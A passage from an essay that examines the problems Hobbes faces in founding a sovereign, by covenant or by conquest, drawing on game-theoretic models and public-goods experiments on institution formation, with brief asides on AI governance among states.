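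Both insist 36% of the time, and both give way 16% of the time, which also leaves them backing different men. They therefore fail to agree in 52% of cases, and each can expect a payoff of only 1.2. Either would have done better to let the other have his way, which is worth 2.

A public coin toss does better still. The players always agree, and each has an even chance of getting 3 or 2, for an average of 2.5. Nobody has to enforce the result, because if the coin lands on Charles and the first player backs him, the second gets 2 by backing him too and nothing by refusing.

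Vanderschraaf (1999), in *Instituting the Hobbesian Commonwealth*, favours choosing the sovereign by lottery because the founders apparently could not agree on any other method. A man with many friends, for example, will want an election, but a man with few will not. He raises this as an objection to Hobbes, though he rejects the critics' claim that the founders would have no good reason to comply. The founders could also disagree about the lottery, since someone who thinks himself stronger may demand better odds. In the two-player example, any odds leave both players with at least 2, so they have every reason to accept some lottery, but they could still quarrel over which one. Equal odds have the advantage of being an obvious choice to settle on.

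Vanderschraaf concludes that random choice may fit Hobbes's theory better than election does. Random choice also weakens the covenant as a justification for the sovereign's power, because subjects who obey a sovereign chosen at random haven't judged him fit to rule. Vanderschraaf argues in the later article, *Instituting the Hobbesian commonwealth* (2001), that instituting a sovereign can produce essentially the same result as conquest.

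Hampton proposes a series of ballots, modelled on American primary elections. In the first round everyone presumably votes for themselves, so nobody wins. In later rounds people move their votes to someone they would be willing to live under and who has a reasonable chance of winning. Hampton expects the least successful to stop voting for themselves first, because they have most to fear from a return to war. In *Electing the Leviathan*, a master's thesis at Boston University, Mikelman (2014) doubts this, since even weak people may have found some safety as servants of a strong master. But he accepts the general mechanism, arguing that people would rather vote for an electable candidate they dislike than for a good one who cannot win, because any sovereign is better than war. As votes move towards the front-runners, one of them eventually gets a majority.

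Ballots take longer than a coin toss, so they need some compensating advantage. Russell Hardin, whom Mikelman quotes, thinks they have none. He argues that people are roughly equal in every way that matters, and so "it hardly matters whom we finally get as our sovereign". If he is right, the players have no conflict over whom to choose, but they still need to coordinate. Two people who value two candidates equally and choose without any signal will pick different ones half the time. With a hundred equally good candidates, they will do so 99% of the time. Hobbes says in *De Cive* that the person put forward stands out from the rest "by his name or some other mark". Mikelman objects that this only restates the problem, since almost anything could be a mark. If Hardin is right, though, almost any mark will do, as long as everyone notices the same one.

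Mikelman argues that some sovereigns are better than others. Hobbes warns that rulers can endanger the state by punishing the innocent or by failing to teach people why they should obey, and he blames the ruler rather than the form of government. He also agrees with Plato that civil wars will not end until sovereigns are philosophers, and hopes that a sovereign will read *Leviathan*. Rulers therefore differ in ways that affect everyone's safety. On this view, ballots have an advantage over a lottery because they use what people have learned about each other while trading, fighting and serving together. But as Mikelman acknowledges, each voter knows only a small part of the population, so most end up voting for a stranger because he is ahead. The winner is someone many of his acquaintances thought qualified, but he may also have had more acquaintances than his rivals.

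Mikelman is more convincing than Hardin about what Hobbes believed, but if he is right, the selection problem may get harder, because people who disagree about the candidates lose more by giving way when the choice of ruler matters more. If the value of the other player's candidate falls from 2 to 1, each player insists on his own candidate 75% of the time in the mixed equilibrium. They then fail to agree 62.5% of the time, and each expects a payoff of only 0.75. A fair lottery would still give each an average of 2.

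The lottery becomes unreliable when one player thinks the other's candidate is worse than having no sovereign. He may agree to the lottery because he hopes to win, but he will reject the result if he loses. The players are then no longer in a coordination game. Hobbes can largely set this case aside because he thinks almost any government is better than civil war. But the case matters for an AI agency, because a government that feels tolerably secure might well prefer no agency to one controlled by its main rival.

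Vanderschraaf suggests another way to lower the stakes. Hobbes assumes that rational people will always see monarchy as the best form of government. Without that assumption, Vanderschraaf says, the founders might vote for a democracy. They would then not have to place one of themselves permanently above the others, though they might still argue about how to count votes. Coordination models come closer to solving the selection problem than any of Hampton's other problems, provided that every serious candidate is better for everyone than no sovereign.

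### Whether people who need a sovereign can hold a ballot

Hampton's solutions have to work for the people she describes, many of whom are too short-sighted to cooperate. Zenzinger argues that such people could not choose a sovereign either. He distinguishes those who don't realise that they will meet again from those who realise it but care little about the future. Neither kind would respond to an offer such as "let me win now, and I'll give way next time". Bargaining also fails, because the first kind will always hold out and the second will lose interest and leave. They also will not shift their votes as Hampton's ballots require, because that means thinking about later rounds.

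This leaves the prudent, who cooperate when they expect others to. Zenzinger asks whether there could be enough of them to found a state but too few to make a state unnecessary. In his model, a prudent person gets 3 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual refusal, and assumes that someone in the same position will tend to choose as she does. The other person will cooperate only if he is prudent and recognises that she is. Zenzinger calculates that if people recognise prudence half the time, the prudent will cooperate only if they make up more than 60% of the population. If people recognise it 60% of the time, the threshold falls to 50%.

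These figures contain a mistake, because he adds the probability that the other person is short-sighted to the probability that he fails to recognise her, although both can be true at once. In one row of his calculation, the total is 1.4. Without the double counting, cooperation is worthwhile when the share of prudent people multiplied by the recognition rate is more than 1/4. Prudent people must then make up more than 50% of the population if the recognition rate is 50%, and more than about 42% if it is 60%.

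The correction makes Hampton's position worse. If people recognise prudence more than half the time, as Zenzinger thinks they would, war can persist only where the prudent are a minority. That minority would have to found the commonwealth and force the majority into it. This short-sighted majority would be subjects by conquest and disobey whenever they thought they could escape punishment.

I think Zenzinger's charge succeeds against Hampton's explanation of the war, but not against every version of the coordination reply. Moehler thinks short-sightedness was the wrong explanation. Far-sighted people will also fail to cooperate if they cannot be sure of one another, and nothing prevents them from bargaining or counting votes. The difficulty is instead to explain why, if they can trust one another enough to set up a sovereign, they can't simply trust one another to keep the peace.

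People who trust each other too little to keep the peace may still be able to found a state, because founding one can require fewer of them to be trustworthy. Skyrms, following Hume, observes that a hunt in which everyone must take part gets harder as the group grows, because each hunter has to trust all the others. With the payoffs from the first joining example, cooperating makes sense only if the chance of success is at least 2/3. If a person has ten neighbours who decide independently, and peace requires all ten to leave her alone, each must be just over 96% likely to do so. If a sovereign can protect her as long as at least five of the ten join too, each needs to be only about 52% likely to join. A group's level of trust could easily fall between these two figures, and the group could then found a state while still needing one.

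This gives Hampton the middle ground she wanted without assuming that anyone is short-sighted. It does assume that half of the neighbours can control the rest, and that those who have joined will help when the sovereign calls them.

### Supplying the enforcers

Hampton models that last difficulty on another of Hume's examples, in which neighbours could all benefit from draining a boggy meadow. Suppose that there are three of them and that the work takes two. In Zenzinger's version, A's outcomes rank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and A is indifferent between two ways in which the meadow stays wet:

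| | Neither of the others helps | One of the others helps | Both of the others help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A helps | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| A does not help | 4 | 4 | 1 |

If nobody else is working, A would waste her effort by joining in. If both others are working, she would rather stay at home and enjoy a dry field. But if exactly one other is working, the project depends on her, so she prefers to help. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, no choice is best regardless of what the others do. Hampton argues that finding police and soldiers for a sovereign has this structure and amounts to a three-way battle of the sexes, in which everyone wants two people to do the work but each would like to be the third.

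The game has four stable outcomes. In three of them two people work and one stays at home, and in the fourth nobody works. So the neighbours first need enough confidence to begin, and then have to decide who stays at home. A lottery could settle that too. If B and C are drawn to work, and each expects the other to turn up, neither can stay away without losing the meadow. By the same reasoning, a new sovereign could pick her first constables by lot, and they would serve without anyone forcing them.

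This is unlikely to work for a state. Hume used the meadow to argue that two neighbours can agree to drain it, because each sees that the project will fail without him, but that it is "difficult, and indeed impossible" for a thousand people to do so. Suppose 100,000 subjects need 1,000 constables, and each volunteers independently with the same probability. The chance that exactly 999 others volunteer, so that one more person makes the difference, is at most about 1.3%. Volunteering is then worth it only for someone who values having a police force nearly eighty times as much as he dislikes serving.

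Drawing names would avoid this uncertainty only if the force needed all 1,000 members to function. But a force of 999 is about as good as one of 1,000, so a constable chosen by lot can desert and his neighbours will be almost as safe as before. If each constable adds a little to everyone's safety, and his own share of it is worth less to him than the risk, he does better to stay at home whatever the others do, and all the subjects are again in a prisoner's dilemma.

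Barry makes this point against Hardin, who reads Hume as saying that social order rests on coordination. According to Barry, Hume's main argument is that a society needs a state once it outgrows a small size, because only a state can solve prisoner's dilemmas among large numbers of people. Hardin could accept this and still say that choosing *which* state to have is a coordination game. But Barry's argument is harder to answer when it comes to empowerment, because he counts armies, police and the rest of the criminal justice system among the public goods that people would rather have others pay for, and a new sovereign needs these before she can make anybody pay.

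The empowerment problem therefore remains in a large society, almost as Hobbes left it. The sovereign could attract recruits by paying wages, but it would need tax collectors to raise the money, and the first collectors would have to start work before there was money to pay them.

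## Conquest as the answer

The other main reply to the objection is that commonwealths can begin by conquest, when people submit to someone who already has an army. If so, there is no need to explain how equals without an enforcer could trust one another enough to create one.

### What the defeated promise

Hobbes describes this route in chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*. To avoid immediate death, a defeated enemy promises that the victor may use his life and labour as he pleases, for as long as the enemy is allowed to live and move about freely. Once the victor accepts and trusts him with his liberty, he becomes what Hobbes calls a servant. The victor's right to rule comes from this promise, not from the victory. A captive in chains has promised nothing, so he may break out and even kill his master "justly". An enemy who has asked for quarter owes nothing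 yet either, because the victor has only put off deciding what to do with him. Hobbes builds this into his definition of conquest in *A Review, and Conclusion*, at the end of the book. Someone who dies in battle or is held in prison is overcome but not conquered, because he has not submitted and so is not a subject.

Conquest removes the selection problem, because the defeated person faces only one candidate. It also removes the need to rely on the neighbours, since Hobbes says that people can submit to a conqueror "singly", so each bargain can stand whatever anybody else decides. A person who submits to a victor comes under the protection of an existing army, and so avoids the danger of disarming for a sovereign by institution while others keep their weapons. Hampton's surrender game, which did not fit a founding among equals, fits this case well.

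Conquest also removes most of the compliance problem, because the victor performs first by sparing the enemy and leaving him unchained. Hobbes's reply to the Foole covers promises where one side has already performed, so it applies to the promise the enemy makes in return. That promise is binding even though it was made under threat. In chapter 14, Hobbes says that covenants people enter out of fear in the state of nature are binding, and his examples include a weak prince who accepts a bad peace from a stronger one. Fear of what will happen if I refuse to promise is only my reason for promising, and it doesn't void the covenant the way fear that the other side will not keep it does.

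The victor has not finished performing, since he has to go on sparing his servant and could change his mind tomorrow. But the servant hardly needs to trust him, because even a poor chance of survival is better than certain death today. The victor also takes a risk, because an unchained servant can run away or attack him in the night. Hobbes warns that whoever performs first betrays himself to his enemy, but a victor with an army can manage without one servant and has people to send after a runaway, so he faces only an ordinary problem of policing.

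### Did Hobbes think that every state began this way?

In *Of Mushrooms and Method*, Paul Sagar argues that Hobbes thought that in practice all sovereignty began by acquisition. In *De Cive*, Hobbes asks his readers to imagine people who have just sprung from the earth like mushrooms, with no obligations to each other. On Sagar's reading, this fiction helped Hobbes work out what rights a sovereign must have, but Hobbes did not believe that states had actually begun that way. Hobbes says in *Leviathan* that Germany, like all other countries in their beginnings, was divided among countless little lords and masters of families who were always at war. In his dialogue on the common laws of England, he says that great monarchies grew out of small families by war, and he lists Egypt, Assyria, Persia and Macedonia along with England, France and Spain.

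Sagar also thinks institution is too implausible for Hobbes to have meant it as a practical proposal. People as suspicious as those in Hobbes's state of nature would hardly stay in one place long enough to agree, and a vote could not immediately produce the force needed to frighten defectors. A new sovereign's subjects would also lack the habit of obedience, which people acquire slowly. Civil wars, the other way into the state of nature, usually end when the strongest leader wins and the losers submit.

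If so, it is odd that Hobbes gave institution so much space. Sagar argues that Hobbes wanted to reconcile readers to governments that had begun badly. Once they saw that even a peaceful founding rests on fear and consent, they would have less reason to reject a conqueror's right to rule. Michael Green of Pomona College gives a related explanation in *Two social contracts* (2013), his seminar notes on Hobbes. People living under a government that began in conquest or fraud might think that a better beginning would have left them freer. Hobbes tells them that even people founding a state in the best conditions would have chosen an absolute sovereign.

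Sagar's evidence that Hobbes traced sovereignty to conquest is good for the great monarchies but weaker for *all* sovereignty. In chapter 20, Hobbes imagines a king who rules one nation "by institution of the people assembled" and another by conquest, and tells him to claim the same rights over both. He doesn't suggest that the first nation is imaginary. His remark that hardly any commonwealth had a justifiable beginning doesn't settle the matter, since the rule of a usurper or a successful rebel also lacks one. Sagar also suggests that nobody before Hobbes understood politics well enough to institute a sovereign. Even if that is right, readers of *Leviathan* might manage it. Whether real states began by conquest is a separate question, which needs historical evidence.

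### How one master could outgrow the rest

Hobbes starts with families because they already contain an enforcer: a parent can overpower a small child. He calls a large family "a little monarchy", but counts it as a commonwealth only when others could not subdue it without risking a war. He claims that children consent to their parents' rule. Sagar replies that young children cannot consent in any plausible sense, and that Hobbes himself says children cannot authorise anyone to act for them. This objection damages Hobbes's theory of authority more than his account of where force comes from, because parents have power over their children whether or not the children consent.

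Chapter 13 supplies the motive for growth. Where people distrust one another, Hobbes thinks the safest course is to master as many of them as possible until no other power is "great enough to endanger" oneself. Hampton describes how this could end in a single sovereign:

1. Someone wins a fight and spares the loser in return for service. The winner can now call on the strength of two people.
2. Others join this master, either because he has beaten them or because they want protection from somebody else.
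3. The resulting groups, which Hobbes calls confederacies, fight one another, and the winners absorb the losers.
4. This continues until one group has no serious rival left.

Conquest goes faster because of a rule in chapter 20. A master owns the use of everything his servant has, including the servant's own servants, so a leader who submits brings his followers with him. Suppose that 1,024 people start alone, and that in each round the groups pair off and the winner of each pair absorbs the loser. One group remains after ten rounds and 1,023 submissions. Each submission is between one winner and one loser, so the 1,024 people never have to reach an agreement all together.

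Growth is harder than the example suggests, because smaller groups can combine against the largest, just as weak individuals can combine against a strong one. Conquest is also a wasteful way to choose a ruler. Hobbes says in chapter 14 that people in the state of nature discover who is stronger only by fighting. Two leaders who both expect to win will therefore fight, even though a lottery would have avoided the battle and both would have gained if the eventual loser had submitted beforehand.

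The American philosopher Robert Nozick reached a similar result without conquest in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his version, people in a state of nature pay agencies to protect them and settle their disputes. When clients of different agencies quarrel, the agencies may fight. If one agency usually wins, the other's clients switch to it because their own agency fails them when they most need protection. Most people in an area end up with one dominant protective association, though nobody set out to create it. Nozick wanted to show that a state could arise without violating anyone's rights, whereas conquest violates them. But he begins with people who mostly respect each other's rights, and he assumes that they can pay an agency and rely on it to defend them later. Hobbes would call that arrangement a covenant and object that it needs someone to enforce it.

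Nozick allows for two other outcomes. Two agencies may each be stronger near their own headquarters and divide the territory, or they may be so evenly matched that they tire of fighting and accept a common judge. The first outcome describes Hobbes's Europe well. Conquest can stop while there are still several sovereigns, each keeping order at home but remaining in a state of nature with the others.

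### Why a conqueror might leave his subjects something

Hobbes's servant puts everything he owns at his master's discretion. The economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) offers one reason the master might leave him some of it. It compares "roving bandits", who rob a place and move on, with a "stationary bandit", who settles down and robs the same people regularly through taxes. The stationary bandit has a reason to leave them something, because he will also tax what they produce next year.

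Suppose that a village would harvest 100 bushels of grain if the villagers expected to keep it all, and that they grow one bushel less for every percentage point they expect to lose. A ruler who settles there can announce a tax rate and keep to it:

| Share taken | Harvest | Ruler gets | Villagers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
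| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ruler does best by taking half. Above that rate, the villagers plant so much less that he loses revenue. Now suppose the villagers have grown 50 bushels, expecting to keep half, and a passing raider arrives. He takes all 50. They may plant nothing next year, but this doesn't matter to him, because any grain he left behind would go to the next raider.

The settled ruler may even spend money on the village. If a flood bank would raise the harvest from 50 bushels to 70 at the same tax rate, he would collect ten more bushels a year, so he would build it for any yearly cost below ten. But he would refuse to spend 15 bushels a year on it, even though the harvest would grow by 20, because he gains only his share of the increase.

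He must also expect to stay in power. If he takes 25 bushels each year and has an even chance of surviving from one year to the next, he can expect 50 in total (25, then half of 25, then a quarter of 25, and so on). He could get the same 50 by seizing one whole harvest and giving up all later ones. If his odds are worse, he does better to act like a raider. His subjects may therefore be safer with a secure ruler than with one who fears losing his throne, which is close to Hobbes's view of rebellion.

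Olson's argument also depends on the ruler needing what his subjects produce. A ruler with his own gold mine has much less reason to care how they fare. The table doesn't cover other abuses, such as imprisoning critics, that may cost a ruler little revenue.

### Why soldiers obey

So far we have assumed that the conqueror already has an army. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, Hume argues that no ruler can take an army's obedience for granted. The governed always have more force than their governors, so government must rest on opinion. Hume says a sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects "like brute beasts", but he had to lead his mamluks, the soldiers who drove them, "like men, by their opinion". One man can do little by his own strength, and any further power he has depends on what people think of his right to rule, or on what they suppose others think.

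Paying the soldiers doesn't remove the difficulty. Hume observes that people look to a ruler for rewards only if he already has authority or they expect him to get it. If a conqueror promises land after the victory, his followers have to fight first, and once he has won, he needs them less and may keep the land for himself. They have some protection if they can find out that he has cheated one of them and then desert together, which gives him a reason to keep his promises in public. But deserting together requires the followers to trust one another to act.

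In *Rule by fear* (1983), Gregory Kavka answers that a ruler can keep power even if none of his followers is loyal. Each obeys because he expects the others to obey orders, including any order to punish him. Suppose that a soldier loses 1 unit of well-being through effort and danger if he obeys, and 10 units if he refuses and his comrades punish him. If the probability that they will punish him is *s*, he loses 10*s* on average by refusing, so he should obey when *s* is above 1/10. If everyone expects obedience, *s* is close to 1 and everyone obeys, but if everyone expects a mutiny, *s* is close to 0 and nobody obeys, so both outcomes are stable.

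Soldiers have orders to punish those who disobey. A soldier who leaves the punishing to others is also disobeying and risks the same penalty. This deals with second-order free riding for as long as the soldiers expect one another to obey. The soldiers can all fear each other, and the ruler need only be the person whose orders they expect each other to follow.

Hume calls fear a "secondary" principle of government, because it works only where opinion has already given the ruler some authority. I think Kavka's argument weakens that claim without refuting it. It shows that fear could keep an army together after all loyalty had gone, but not how fear alone could assemble the army, since each soldier must first have some reason to expect the others to obey.

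So conquest depends on coordination too. With payoffs like these, a soldier, like a founder deciding whether to join a new commonwealth, should do his part if he is confident enough that the others will. The soldier has more evidence to go on, because he obeyed his commander yesterday and saw the others do the same, whereas the founder has never seen anyone obey the new sovereign.

The victor also has an advantage that no candidate in an assembly has. The founders need some mark to distinguish one person from the rest, and may quarrel over what it should be. Everybody notices a victory and knows that the others have noticed it, so even people who would have preferred another ruler can see whom their neighbours are likely to obey. A reputation for power can have some of the same effect before the final battle. The lecture notes from Pomona College draw on chapter 10 of *Leviathan*, where Hobbes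 says that people ally themselves with someone they believe to be powerful. Their support makes him powerful, which attracts more supporters.

The same process can run backwards. Sagar points to a line in *Behemoth*, Hobbes's history of the English Civil Wars, which says that the power of the mighty depends entirely on the people's beliefs. A lost battle or a rumour of mutiny can persuade soldiers that their comrades are about to desert, which gives each of them a reason to desert first. Hobbes seems to have seen the danger. In *A Review, and Conclusion*, he says that an ordinary subject may submit to an invader once his means of living lie behind the invader's lines, but that a soldier must stay as long as his old sovereign keeps an army in the field and feeds him. He also adds a new law of nature, that people should defend in war the authority that protects them in peace. These rules define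 a soldier's duty, but he may still run if he expects the rest of his company to do so.

Sandra Field's *Hobbes and the Question of Power* (2014) distinguishes a sovereign's authority (*potestas*) from his effective power (*potentia*), which is what he can actually bring about. In Hobbes's early works, the covenant is supposed to provide both. Field argues that by *Leviathan* he had begun to treat effective power as dependent on how people combine, with or without a covenant, and that it can rise or fall sharply. A conqueror therefore has to keep his subjects' support after they have submitted.

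Conquest still has an advantage over a covenant of everyone with everyone, because it can begin with a group small enough for its members to know and watch one another. A family or a gang of ten can learn to act together, then use that ability to recruit or defeat the next ten. Each step needs some trust or fear within the group, but the whole population never has to commit at once. This answers the empowerment problem better than Hobbes's account of institution does. Because conquest depends on the group, the conqueror must keep enough followers willing to act. That limit might weaken for a single winner in AI if machines could do the enforcing.

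### Does submission create authority?

Hobbes thinks that a servant has a duty to obey his conqueror even if he obeys out of fear. His main argument is that people who institute a sovereign also act from fear, although they fear each other and not the person they choose. If fear made promises void, nobody in any kind of commonwealth would have an obligation to obey.

Green's students found two weaknesses in this. One thought it matters who makes the threat. If I hire a bodyguard because I am afraid of my neighbours, the bodyguard has done nothing to frighten me, which is a good reason to think our agreement fair. A victim of extortion has no such reason. The other student accepted the comparison but argued in the opposite direction. If a promise at sword-point is void, and the founding covenant is the same sort of promise, then the covenant is void too, and states must rest on something other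 than consent. Hobbes rules this out because he treats it as obvious that people can found a state by covenant, which the objection in this dispute denies.

Green is more sympathetic to Hobbes than his students were. In *Hobbes's Social Contract*, he points out that nearly everyone accepts that some promises made under threat of death are binding. An army that surrenders and then attacks its unsuspecting captors does something wrong, even though it surrendered only to avoid annihilation. The practice of surrender saves lives, and it would collapse if such promises weren't binding. But Green notes that a surrendering army usually gets to go home, whereas a conquered people has to live under the victor. A duty to stop fighting is also much less demanding than a duty to obey someone for life.

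John Locke, writing a generation after Hobbes, argued that an unjust conqueror gains no more title than a robber who holds a dagger to a man's throat and makes him sign away his estate. Hobbes can reply that the robber wrongs his victim because there are laws against robbery, while in the state of nature nothing is unjust and the victor was free to kill. Sparing the loser is then a real benefit, and the victor may ask for obedience in return. Someone who thinks that killing people without cause is wrong even where there is no government will not accept this reply, because the victor has only stopped threatening to do something he had no right to do.

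A conqueror makes his covenant directly with his subjects, which also raises the problem of whether he can break it. Hobbes avoids this problem in the case of institution, because there the sovereign promises nothing. In the case of conquest, he answers that the servant, as he calls the conquered subject, has authorised everything his master does, so the master cannot wrong him, even by killing him for disobedience. But the servant's duty depends on keeping his life and bodily liberty. If the master puts him in chains, that in effect ends the covenant, and the servant owes nothing and may escape.

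The answer matters to the victor too, because subjects who think they have a duty to obey need fewer guards. Hume thought this belief comes mostly with time, since people tend to assume that an old government has a right to rule. Hobbes advises conquerors to ask for future obedience, not for approval of how they won. Both points suggest that a conqueror's authority, if he acquires any, depends more on how he governs afterwards than on promises made under threat. Protection seems the most promising basis for it, and Hobbes says that subjects' obligations last only while the sovereign can protect them. But a ruler who protects people only from himself is running a protection racket. His claim to obedience is much stronger when he also protects them from one another and from other conquerors.

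## Experiments in which groups may create their own punisher

Conquerors and founders both depend on what people expect of one another, which we cannot learn from models. Economists and biologists have therefore run experiments in which groups of students, playing for small sums of money, decide whether to set up a punisher. Most use the public goods game, a prisoner's dilemma for more than two people.

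In one version of the experiment, from *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009), four players get 20 points each and decide how many to put into a common pot. Every point in the pot gives 0.4 points to each player, including those who contributed nothing. If all four contribute everything, the pot holds 80 points and each player gets 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. But if one player keeps her 20 points while the others contribute all of theirs, she ends up with 44 (her own 20, plus 24 from a pot of 60) and the others get 24 each. Each point she contributes returns only 0.4 points to her, so she does better by keeping it whatever the others do.

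In ten groups that played this game for 20 rounds without a punisher, the average contribution fell from 12.4 points in the first round to 0.7 in the last.

### Volunteering and then voting

Kosfeld and colleagues gave eleven other groups the chance to found an organisation at the start of every round:

1. Each player says whether she is willing to join an organisation whose members must contribute all their points.
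2. The volunteers learn how many of them there are, and vote. The organisation exists only if they all agree, and its members then share a cost of 2 points.
3. Everyone plays the public goods game. Members contribute everything. Outsiders contribute what they like, and nobody can punish them.

If outsiders contribute nothing, the payoffs are:

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
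| None | – | 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 36 |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44 |
| 4 | 31.5 | – |

An organisation is worth founding only if it has at least three members. Players who care only about their own points should therefore end up with three members and one free rider, because each of the three knows that the organisation will fail without her. Hampton's boggy meadow has the same structure, since each neighbour would like to be the one who stays at home.

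The players mostly refused to found an organisation that left anyone out. They founded one in 95 of 220 rounds (43%), and 79 of the 95 included all four players. When exactly three volunteered, they went ahead only 23% of the time, though each would have gained 3.3 points. When all four volunteered, they went ahead 69% of the time overall and 94% of the time in the last five rounds. In a second version, each point in the pot gave every player 0.65 points, so each of three members would have earned 38.3 points instead of 20. Groups with three volunteers still went ahead only 37% of the time, compared with 91% for groups with four.

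Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this to fairness. In the first version, a member of a three-player organisation gains 3.3 points but finishes 20.7 points behind the free rider. She will refuse if each point of that gap bothers her as much as losing about a sixth of a point. But the same four people played together for 20 rounds, so somebody who cared only about money could also refuse as a tactic. Refusing leaves the free rider with about 20 points instead of the 44 she hoped for, and she may decide to join next time.

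In the first version, the average contribution roughly doubled, from 5.0 points to 10.6, when groups could found an organisation. In the second, where people contributed a good deal even without that option, the average rose from 12.4 to 14.1, which could be due to chance.

Outsiders in this experiment are much safer than Hobbes's dissenters, who remain at war with a majority that now has a sovereign. These outsiders are more like a government that declines to sign a treaty but still benefits when others keep it. In this respect, the experiment poses a harder problem than Hobbes's, and one closer to what states face.

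### From four players to twelve

*The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation* (Detemple and Kosfeld, 2025) ran a similar game with groups of four, eight and twelve. Each player had 10 points, and every point put into the pot became 2.4 points, which the whole group shared equally. Members of an organisation each paid 1 point for it. Whatever the size of the group, an organisation containing half the group therefore gave its members 11 points each, and one containing everybody gave them 23. Players who cared only about money would have had no reason to behave differently in a larger group.

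| | 4 players | 8 players | 12 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 14 | 15 | 11 |
| Rounds in which an organisation formed | 39% | 15% | 11% |
| Proposed organisations that included everyone | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Approval when at least three-quarters, but not all, volunteered | 44% | 11% | 13% |
| Average contribution, out of 10 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

The rate at which institutions form falls steeply in the larger groups, to 15% and 11%, though "almost never", the phrase in the paper's abstract, is a little strong.

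Part of the explanation is the rule that all volunteers must agree. In groups of every size, about a fifth of the players voted against every nearly complete organisation that came up. If one person stays out and each volunteer has a 20% chance of being such a refuser, three volunteers will all agree about 51% of the time, seven about 21%, and eleven about 9%. The refusers nearly always voted for the organisation when everybody had volunteered, so they were not hostile to the organisation itself.

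The other part concerns the people who stayed out. After the volunteers had rejected a nearly complete organisation, each outsider volunteered in the next round 45% of the time in groups of four, but only 28% in the larger groups. So refusing a partial deal put some pressure on a lone holdout, but it worked less well on each holdout in a larger group, where there were usually several. If three holdouts decide independently and each has a 28% chance of giving way, all three will do so about 2% of the time.

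If only two or three states could build the most advanced AI, their position would be closer to that of the four players, and refusing to go ahead without the last state might persuade it to join. A treaty that needed every state's consent would be closer to the groups of twelve, or worse, since one government could block it merely because another had stayed out.

A bargain among a few parties is easier to complete, but it may be worthless if even one stays out. Three of the four players could still profit from an organisation without the fourth, but if one of three AI powers stayed out and kept racing, the other two might gain nothing by stopping. The comparison is rough because the players had equal resources and could not talk, whereas governments differ greatly in power and can make threats or offer side payments.

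A majority vote would stop one refuser from blocking everyone else, but somebody would have to make the outvoted minority comply. Detemple and Kosfeld point out that the lack of anyone to do this often caused the problem in the first place. They contrast the Paris climate agreement, which relies on voluntary targets, with the European Emissions Trading System, which uses majority votes backed by existing institutions.

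### Getting people to pay the punisher

In both of those experiments, members of an organisation paid for it automatically. Other researchers let the players decide whether to pay, which allows second-order free riding.

*Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment* (Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment with 25 groups of five biology students over 35 rounds. In each round, a student could sit out and receive a fixed 40 cents. Those who played decided whether to contribute to a common pot and whether to pay a tax to a central authority. The authority was created if at least one student paid the tax.

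The students first tried two kinds of authority. The lenient kind fined only people who did not contribute to the pot, while the strict kind also fined people who did not pay the tax. Under the strict authority, 96.5% contributed and the average student earned 86 cents a round, compared with 61.4% and 63 cents under the lenient one.

The students had to choose an authority for the last 15 rounds. Fifteen groups held a single majority vote, binding for all 15 rounds, and 12 of them chose the strict authority. In the other ten groups, each student could move between a strict and a lenient community in every round. In eight of these groups, most students started in the lenient community. Support for the strict authority across the ten groups grew from about 20% in the first five rounds to 55% in the last five, but the delay reduced the students' earnings. They averaged 64 cents a round, against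 86 cents in the groups that had voted.

Questionnaires suggest that students who could move had hoped everyone would play fair without being forced to. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that voting worked better because the decision was final, which encouraged people to think ahead, and because it bound everyone at once. A student who voted for the strict authority accepted a burden on condition that the others would bear it too, as Hobbes's subjects do when they covenant. But unlike Hobbes's founders, these voters had already lived under both authorities for several rounds. The losers also could not ignore the result, whereas Hobbes's critics doubt that the losers would obey.

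People can also arrive at a strict authority without a vote. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, put 238 students in Vienna into 18 groups of 12 to 14 for 50 rounds. In every round, each student chose one of four options:

- a game without punishment;
- a game in which contributors could punish free riders themselves, at their own expense;
- a game with a punishment fund, which players had to pay for in advance;
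- staying out, for a small fixed payment.

A contribution cost 1 unit, which the experimenters tripled and divided among the other players in the same game. Paying into the fund cost another 0.5. In nine groups, the fund was lenient and fined only those who did not contribute. In the other nine, it was strict and also fined contributors who had not paid into the fund. A majority settled on the strict fund in six of its nine groups, and on the lenient fund in none. Support for the strict fund rose from 36% of players in the first round to 63% in the last, while support for the lenient fund fell from 31% to 19%.

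The fines explain the difference. Each person who paid into the fund added 1 unit to the fine on everyone who was liable. If *k* other players have paid under the strict fund, someone who contributes and pays spends 1.5 units, someone who does neither loses *k*, and someone who only contributes loses 1 + *k*. A player therefore does best by doing both if she expects at least two others to pay. Under the lenient fund, a contributor who doesn't pay escapes all fines, so she always saves 0.5 units by not paying. Fining non-payers turns the empowerment problem from a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game in which players need very little trust in each other.

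The students paid into the lenient fund in only 54 of 1,149 decisions, but into the strict fund in 3,155 of 3,174.

On average, four or five students in each group chose the strict fund in the first round, so the fund usually had enough supporters to work from the start. The students had also played 25 practice rounds beforehand. The experiment therefore shows how a punisher can grow once a few people support it, but it is weaker evidence about why the first few would support one if they had never seen one work.

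*An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) likewise found that most people chose a paid punisher over punishing others themselves when those who did not punish also faced punishment. They chose this even though the punisher costs money when nobody misbehaves. The paper describes the paid punisher's supporters as "stably trapping each other".

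A new enforcer may be too weak to fine everyone who deserves it. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* compared funds that differed in whom they punished first. When resources were scarce, a fund that first punished people who had not paid into it attracted enough support to also punish people who had not contributed to the public good. A fund with the opposite priority had too few supporters and ran short of money. When resources were more plentiful, the order made no difference. This suggests that a new sovereign with few constables might do better to pursue tax evaders before thieves.

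### Winning power and being given it

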